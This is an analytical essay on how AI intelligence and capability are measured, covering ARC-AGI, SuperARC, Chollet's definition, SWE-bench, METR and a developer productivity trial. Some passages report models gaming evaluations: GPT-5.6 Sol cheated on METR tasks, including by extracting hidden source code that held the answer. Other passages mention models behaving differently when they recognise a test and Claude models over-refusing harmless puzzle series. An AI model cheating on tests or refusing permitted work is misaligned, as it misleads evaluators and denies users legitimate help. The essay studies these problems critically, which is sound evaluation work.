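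He gives each model an ability score by fitting a curve of success against difficulty and finding where it crosses 50%. Ten of the twelve models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.76. This is some evidence that the test measures something general, but the ten models range so widely, from small, cheap ones to the best OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, that almost any reasonable exam would rank them in roughly the same order.

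Hernández-Orallo's most ambitious claim is that questions too hard for today's models could still distinguish much stronger ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted curve falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified series is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window".

GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten series in the window in most of its attempts. Because there are only ten, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so its true rate in the window could be well above one third. The evidence that the series are hard is somewhat stronger, because for seven of the ten, none of the six strongest models succeeded in most attempts. The next generation of models might still solve most of them. The test would then need harder series, which it can generate on demand.

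Some of the failures were refusals, which don't show a lack of ability. Anthropic's models refused many questions, possibly because their safety filters misclassified the odd-looking series as attempts to bypass safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused questions to another Anthropic model. That model supplied about two fifths of the answers credited to Fable 5.1, so the score reflects both models. The refusals were concentrated among the harder series, including eight of the ten above 190 bits. Leaving out the remaining non-answers doesn't change the main correlation.

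### Human culture in the reference machine

C-test ONE relies on a human standard, which Legg and Hutter aimed to avoid in measuring intelligence. A series is easy if its rule is easy to express in the language and culture that the reference machine has absorbed, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the text is in English and dominated by Western culture. An intelligent machine with no knowledge of Michelin stars or umami would do badly, and French made the same objection to the imitation game. The test is also less suitable for animals or for agents that learn from scratch.

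Using a language model as the reference machine lets the test include rules about calendars or chemical elements at a sensible difficulty, because such rules can then be short. Hernández-Orallo also argues that some reference machine is unavoidable, and that one based on human language at least makes the scores meaningful to people.

He intends models to use what they know, for example by continuing "William I, William II, Henry I" because they remember the kings of England. He relates this to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which draws on existing knowledge, and fluid intelligence, which is used to work out new patterns. Each rule in the test combines retrieval of facts with transformations, such as reversing a word or alternating two lists. The models tended to fail on series with many transformations and little retrieval. A single score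 doesn't show this difference, and a model could raise its score by learning more facts without getting better at finding patterns.

C-test ONE also returns to passive series, so it does not measure exploration or the ability to act in a changing environment. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step.

### SuperARC

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues instead try to remove human knowledge from their tests. The name alludes to ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles. In the main test, they gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one.

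They sorted the correct answers by how much insight they seemed to show. Take the sequence 01001000100001. A model can "print" it by copying out the digits, or give an "ordinal" answer by listing the positions of the 1s, which are 2, 5, 9 and 14. The best kind of answer would be a rule, such as "write one 0 and a 1, then two 0s and a 1, then three, and so on". The score is:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

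Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that are correct rules, correct ordinal answers and correct prints. Each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well those answers compress the sequences. A model that prints every sequence correctly can score at most 0.01.

GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any language model, 0.042 out of a maximum of 1. It reproduced every sequence, but always by listing positions, so its score is 1 × 0.419/10. Claude 3.5 got 80% of the sequences wrong but still scored 0.033, because 6% of its answers were real rules. Gemini and several others printed every sequence and scored about 0.008. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for computer programs that produce number sequences, most of the correct programs only printed the numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the models were repeating the sequences without understanding them.

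The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a model may have seen the Fibonacci numbers with their formula many times. They kept only the binary sequences for the final scores. In C-test ONE, the same recognition would count as part of a model's ability. Both choices are defensible, but the two tests measure different things, so a model could score low on one and high on the other.

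Hernández-Orallo, who has a rival test, criticises SuperARC for using a fixed list of sequences and for not requiring them to be unquestionable. He finds it unsurprising that models asked for the pattern behind a string of 0s and 1s mostly answer "print the sequence". His criticism seems largely right, because a short binary string often has no description clearly shorter than itself. For a string with no pattern at all, printing it is the correct answer, yet the scoring formula gives that answer almost no credit.

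The comparison with an ideal score also needs care, because Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give the perfect score of 1 to their own method of estimating complexity. It has that score by design, since it also defines what a good answer is. The method runs a huge number of tiny programs, records how often each short string comes out, and counts the frequent strings as simple.

The method also depends on which tiny programs one runs. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020), which defends the method, argues that the choice of reference machine matters much less in practice than it could in theory, unless somebody designs a machine to distort the results. The similar rankings in C-test ONE are consistent with this.

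SuperARC's results are best read as a finding about language models of 2024 and early 2025. When asked for a formula and given no reason to prefer a short one, those models usually gave an answer that was certain to be correct. A model that can compress a sequence may still print it in full if that satisfies the request. The test would therefore be more convincing if it asked for the shortest formula, or for the next ten digits, which a model can't supply by copying.

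## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

Prior knowledge raises models' scores on C-test ONE, and SuperARC is designed to prevent this. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence in a way that directly accounts for prior knowledge. Chollet objects to measuring skill at fixed tasks because developers can raise it as much as they like by building knowledge into a system or giving it enough practice.

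We can safely infer that a person who plays excellent chess is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so she must have learned it with a general ability that she could have used to learn something else. The inference fails for the chess computer Deep Blue, because its engineers did most of the work of turning knowledge of chess into skill. Chollet concludes that no task demonstrates intelligence by itself except learning many different new tasks.

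### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. In his account, a learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed set of abilities for that task. If a training algorithm produces a chess network, for example, the algorithm is the learner and the network is the skill program. The tester tries the skill program in new situations but assigns the intelligence score to the learner.

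The definition uses three quantities, each a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Prior knowledge (P) is the share of that program that the learner's initial state already accounts for.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that practice offers the learner. Information counts again if the learner failed to absorb it the first time.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share still missing when one combines the learner's initial state with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

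Chollet at one point describes GD as the share that the practice solution explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, and the rest of his argument depends on the formula's version.

One of Chollet's examples shows why practice may not be enough. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". If the next number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet accepts that this seems to conflict with Occam's razor but argues that being ready for an uncertain future takes more information than compressing the past.

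In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

value of the task × skill × GD / (P + E)

The score is the average over all tasks in the chosen range. A system that learns a task only some of the time gets proportionately less credit for it.

Suppose two systems learn a game whose shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 100 bits of relevant knowledge. Ten practice games contain another 300 bits, 30 in each, and the systems must supply the remaining 600 by generalising. The fast learner takes in all 30 bits of a practice game in one play. The slow learner takes in only 3 bits per play, so it must play each game ten times. The first play contains 30 bits that are new to it, the second 27, and so on down to 3, for a total of 165 bits per game and 1,650 bits over all ten games.

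| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1.65 |
| Score, if the task's value is 1 | 1.5 | 0.34 |

Both eventually play equally well, but the fast learner's score is more than four times higher. If a developer had built in the whole solution, P would be 1 and GD would be 0, so the score would be zero however well the system played. Block's lookup table would score zero for the same reason, whereas Legg and Hutter were willing to call it intelligent.

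Chollet's definition is not purely behavioural. Two systems can behave identically but have different scores, because P depends on what each system contained before it began learning. The score also cannot be calculated in general, since all three quantities rely on Kolmogorov complexity.

Someone must also choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts choosing tasks that matter to people, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. Separating knowledge from intelligence is harder. He wants to control for knowledge of the world but counts assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is subjective, because an inborn ability to navigate a flat map could count as either.

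*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet claims little more than that, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research and says that others may be valid too.

### How the ARC puzzles handle prior knowledge

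Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that coloured shapes fall as if under gravity.

The puzzles rely only on "Core Knowledge", which some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. It covers objects and simple physics, small numbers, basic geometry, and the idea that some things pursue goals. Chollet excluded language, learned symbols such as arrows, and concepts such as "cat". These limits are meant to hold prior knowledge, P, constant. Nobody measures P, and the designers assume that every test-taker has roughly the same relevant knowledge.

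Chollet's rule was that systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test. This rule clearly excludes language models. When a trained model is given a new puzzle, the model is the learner, so under his definition everything relevant it absorbed in training counts as prior knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, scores these models anyway.

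Hernández-Orallo complains that Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role in the test". People designed most of the puzzles by hand, and the designers judge difficulty by how well people do. He is right about the first two versions, which measure skill at solving new puzzles without dividing it by prior knowledge or experience. For example, the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, so its skill depended on its programmer's prior knowledge.

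The third version comes closer to the definition because it measures practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the foundation, describes 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then win, over several levels of increasing difficulty.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes, compared with a human baseline:

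(human actions / player's actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that needs 100 gets 1% for that level, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Later levels count more. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used about five times the human number of actions. A model that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%, so a model that scores below 1% left most levels unfinished.

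*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier competition, treats this action efficiency as learning efficiency. The two are related, but models use actions to carry out a plan as well as to discover the rules, and the measure doesn't count time spent thinking. The games still don't measure what a model knew beforehand, which is one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula.

The designers used program length to check that the games differ from one another. They counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game takes 1,000 lines to solve, the check flags the pair only when a program of 1,000 lines or fewer can solve both, so it catches little except near-duplicates.

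### The scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles released in March 2025, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

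The difference came from the harness, the software around a model in a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all models and lets each one carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it also preserves the private reasoning behind earlier moves and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

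The newest scores on the Standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about results that ARC Prize released in December. The scores warrant some caution until they are checked against ARC Prize's own figures.

| Model | Date listed | Standard harness | Maker's context management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
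| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. People can therefore solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

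The baseline has also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original standard as the second-best of ten players and reports a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The foundation's April revision used a somewhat easier baseline, roughly the median of the players who completed each level, which probably explains why the same model then scored 0.50%. Neither change matters much compared with a rise to 62.7%.

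### One model, two scores

OpenAI had complained in July about the common harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, its GPT-5.6 Sol model went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text.

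The same effect is stronger for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 percentage points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

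Chollet objects to harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them along with the cost. This seems a reasonable way to judge whether OpenAI's context management is cheating. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn these games. The Standard score is more useful for comparing Astra with another company's model.

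With OpenAI's context management, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's main formula includes experience but not computing cost, so the number of actions is more relevant by that standard.

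### General learning or training for the format

One explanation for the rise is that models became much better at learning unfamiliar things. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, and random play almost never solves a level, so a model can't succeed by recalling answers or by luck. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that Chollet expected any rapid improvement to be real progress towards general AI. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model "a meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns new environments.

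Models also play differently now. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games from the spring, when the best models scored below 1%. They often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations into an understanding of the game. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as *Tetris* or *Breakout*, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Astra, by contrast, invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record objects, rules and unfinished plans. That looks like learning, although a model could also have picked up the habit of taking such notes from training on similar games.

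The rival explanation is that developers trained their models for the puzzle format, which they could do without the private puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones, perhaps millions of times. New puzzles will then resemble something in the training data.

ARC Prize believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its best evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

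Small specialised systems can score well on a test by training for its format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of that test's public evaluation puzzles but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The model isn't generally intelligent, and its skill didn't carry over very well even to harder puzzles in the same format. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, which Faisal compares with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

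Good scores on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 also don't guarantee good scores on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In July, Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the puzzles and 30.16% on the games. In November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. These gaps show that ARC-AGI-2 measures something much narrower than the ability to learn any new task. They don't prove that anyone trained these models for the puzzles, because the games also require exploration and memory of earlier events.

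The evidence about ARC-AGI-3 itself is less clear. Researchers who built a harness around three public games found that it did not help equally with other games. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both a variant of one game and another game without a harness. With a harness from Duke University, it scored 97.1% on the first but still 0% on the second. Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much more consistent results in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They report about 99% with unchanged Claude models, though only on the public games, and ARC Prize has not verified the result.

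If Zeng and colleagues are right, the models of mid-2026 already had most of the abilities that the games require but lacked a good way of organising them. Part of the later rise in scores may then reflect better organisation, which developers could have taught with games or with something quite different, such as programming. Competition entries also did well on private games. Faisal reports that the winning system, which could run offline, scored 72.56%, so a team that aims directly at ARC-AGI-3 can score highly on games it hasn't seen.

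The two explanations predict different results on unfamiliar formats. A model that learned to learn should do well on its first attempt at a new kind of test, while a model trained on thousands of similar games should do much worse. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Running the existing GPT-6 Astra on it, with the same context management, would be more informative than running models trained after its release. An easier check would be to disguise the current games, for example as lists of coordinates instead of grids, and see how much the scores fall.

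For now, both explanations are probably partly right. Training for the format plausibly explains much of the rise on the grid puzzles. It is less likely to explain all of Astra's results, given how different the private games are and how few actions Astra needed. But scoring those results by Chollet's definition requires knowing how much relevant practice Astra had in training, which can't be determined from the games.

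### Why ARC Prize does not call the top model generally intelligent

ARC Prize defines general AI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model meets this definition. The games have a narrow format, their rules involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal that a player can reach. Few real problems are like that. Someone starting a business, for example, has to cope with luck and with competitors who change their plans, and may never learn whether a different decision would have worked better.

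ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of general AI, and it describes its tests as measures of the remaining gap between machines and people. This counters any suspicion that the foundation is moving the goalposts, as Chen and colleagues accuse others of doing. Such tests are much better at showing that a gap exists than at showing that none is left. Even a low score needs careful interpretation, since Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its own reasoning.

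Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 will test the ability to create new ideas, which ARC-AGI-3 hardly measures. Players of ARC-AGI-3's games have to discover rules that a designer has already written.

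## From test scores to other tasks and settings

A programmer reads that a model solved 80% of the problems in a coding test, and concludes that it will solve about 80% of hers. Her inference relies on three premises:

1. The problems in the test represent the kind of work she needs.
2. The score reflects the model's ability to program and not something else.
3. She will use the model under conditions similar to those of the test.

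Any of these can be false while the others are true. The test might contain only small bug fixes, while she needs a whole new program. The model might have seen the problems in training. The test might have described every problem in full, while she tends to type one vague sentence. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, but the inference can fail even if a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

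### Whether the questions are a fair sample

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition that bans calculators, so its questions contain numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues use it as an example of an unrepresentative sample. Language models struggle with larger numbers, so a model could do well on AIME and badly on similar problems that contain them.

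The standard way to avoid this is to define the class of tasks and draw from it at random. Of the 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% used any random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on questions that were easily available, and 27.0% did so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Random sampling also requires some agreement about what belongs to the class. One can draw at random from all the bug reports in a software project, but nobody has a list of all reasoning problems. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what was meant to be measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

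Even a perfect random sample leaves some uncertainty. A score of 80% on 30 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. Only 16.0% of the articles gave any estimate of uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models.

When two experts read the same article for the review, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But the shortage of random samples is too large for either problem to explain.

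### One ability or many

An unrepresentative sample would matter less if all tasks depended on a single ability, because almost any set of tasks would then reveal it. For people this is partly true. In the simplest statistical model of the general factor, g, each person's score on a test has two parts:

score = loading × g + whatever is specific to that test

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on g. If two tests have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. Psychologists estimate the loadings from the correlations. Some groups of tests correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, which suggests that they also share narrower abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the dominant theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory has g at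 the top, broad abilities such as memory and fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies the same kind of model to benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together. They should also correlate less with benchmarks of other abilities than with each other, or there would be no reason to think they measure mathematical reasoning in particular.

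Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. This is probably also why Hernández-Orallo found that his letter-and-word series ranked models in much the same order. But we can infer less from such correlations in models than in people, because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything.

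Suppose three old models score 20, 25 and 30 in mathematics and 30, 25 and 20 in translation. Three new models score 50 points higher on both. Across all six models, the correlation between mathematics and translation is 0.95, yet within each generation it is −1. Someone who chose the new model with the highest mathematics score would get the worst translator of the three. A combined index can still show that newer models are better than older ones, but it is a poor guide to whether one of them can do a particular job.

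The factors also depend on which models one includes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that two analyses of language models found different factors within a few months of each other. This method works well for humans because their populations are stable enough, but the population of language models changes with every release.

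An alternative is to measure several abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) borrows the psychologists' hierarchy and defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It awards up to 10 percentage points in each of ten areas. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, though GPT-5's marks ranged from zero in one area to full marks in two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls the result jagged, with high proficiency in areas that depend on knowledge and critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories.

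A person with full marks in two of these areas would be very unlikely to score zero in a third, so this is good evidence against inferring a model's other abilities from its strengths. Both models are old, and newer ones may have fewer gaps. Some gaps are also easier to fill in a machine than in a person. For example, a harness that saves notes gives a model a kind of long-term memory.

A plain average hides such gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead considers a range of averages, some of which penalise weak areas more. If we take the square root of each score, average the roots and square the result, GPT-5 drops from 57% to 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, both drop to zero. No single average suits every purpose, because a model with no long-term memory could be useless as a personal assistant but good at translating a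 letter.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing each system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties and reporting the whole profile. A system might beat the median person on all ten, a standard most people would not meet. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

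A profile is useful for prediction only if we also know which abilities a task needs. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026, published in *Nature*) rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two cover what makes a question harder without requiring more ability. One is volume, because a model is more likely to make a mistake in ten easy sums than in one. The other is how unusual the question is, since a model may remember the answer to a common one.

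Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, with a written description and examples for every level. A false-belief test, for example, might need level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it gets half the questions right, using only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Unlike a percentage score, this measure depends little on the mix of questions in the test. For example, LLaMa-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many level 5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

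The ratings help to explain some contradictory results. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on the GSM8K benchmark and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in three kinds of reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and a typical one needs level 2 or lower on all three. Typical OlymMATH Hard questions need about level 4, and sometimes 5. The model can plainly reason up to a point, but someone could cite the first score to argue that it can reason, or the second to argue that it can't.

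Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks measures what its designers claim. To pass, a benchmark had to cover a good range of difficulty on the intended abilities and place low demands on all others. No benchmark met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but by their ratings it mainly tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, so a benchmark that narrowly failed may not be much worse than one that would have passed.

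They trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 language models to estimate the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The program uses only the question's ratings, including one for how easy it is to guess. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Using the model's average score as the prediction also scores 0.5, because every question then gets the same estimate.

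| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average error in the predicted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From tasks used in training the program | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks, scoring 0.84, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings evidently capture something that carries over from one test to another, while the fine-tuned model relied more on the wording of the questions it had seen.

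Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This seems too generous. In the research, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and an AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. Ordinary accuracy can also mislead here, because OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly. A program that always predicted success for o1 would therefore be right 84% of the time without identifying any of the questions o1 gets wrong.

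This is still the best evidence that one can predict performance beyond the original test. It makes the vague requirement that a test represent a class of tasks more precise by requiring its questions to cover the demands those tasks make. But even the "new" benchmarks consisted of written questions with definite answers, much like those used in training the program. Few of the questions were very hard, and none of the tasks involved working for days on a project with other people. An AUROC of 0.75 also leaves one pair in four in the wrong order.

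### Scores that reflect something else

A test can contain the right kind of problem and still give a misleading score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. The model reads a description of a bug and has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the test.

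One reason was that many of the checks were faulty. Software engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the checks required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, they required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description. Other checks required work beyond what was described. One description mentioned only one bug, in a mathematical function, but the checks also required fixes for two other bugs.

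That makes about 82 problems out of 500 that are extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement.

The other reason was that the models' training data had included some of the answers. The problems come from public software projects, which AI developers commonly use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

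Faulty checks lower a model's score and remembered answers raise it, so a score could be about right by accident. A model that remembers the original fix also knows which function name the checks expect, so it can pass faulty checks that a better programmer who has never seen the fix could fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it recalled the change from the project's release notes. The audit doesn't establish how much of any model's score came from memory, but further gains near the top would have to come largely from the faulty problems, where memory helps most.

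OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It has since audited that test too, by which time the best scores on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise could reflect better programming, more exposure to the problems, or both.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating during the test. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that it completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, the length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted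 hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how one counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is sensible for measuring how often the model did the task as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting a high score by any means. Leaving out these attempts would be unbiased only if the model cheated at random. If it cheats more on tasks it finds hard, the remaining attempts will make it look better than it is. Leaving them out also removed all the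 data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so a user who words her requests differently might see more or less cheating than METR did.

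### Performance in use

Real work can differ from a test even when the problems are similar and the score is sound. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. They completed 246 tasks in mature software projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

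The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%, but it increased the time by 19% on average.

The models' test scores may still have been accurate, because a coding benchmark measures how often a model's solution passes the checks, whereas the trial measured how long a person took to finish the job. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour without AI. With AI, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and waiting, and 20 minutes reviewing the result. If the result is good 60% of the time and she otherwise does the task herself, she needs 54 minutes on average, so AI saves a little time. If the review takes 30 minutes instead, she needs 64 minutes on average, so AI slows her down even though the model's success rate is the same.

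Reviewing AI-generated code probably takes longer in a mature project with high standards than in a small one. Experienced developers also have less to gain from AI tools, because they already know where to look. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. The trial included only 16 developers and provides little evidence about beginners or people starting new projects.

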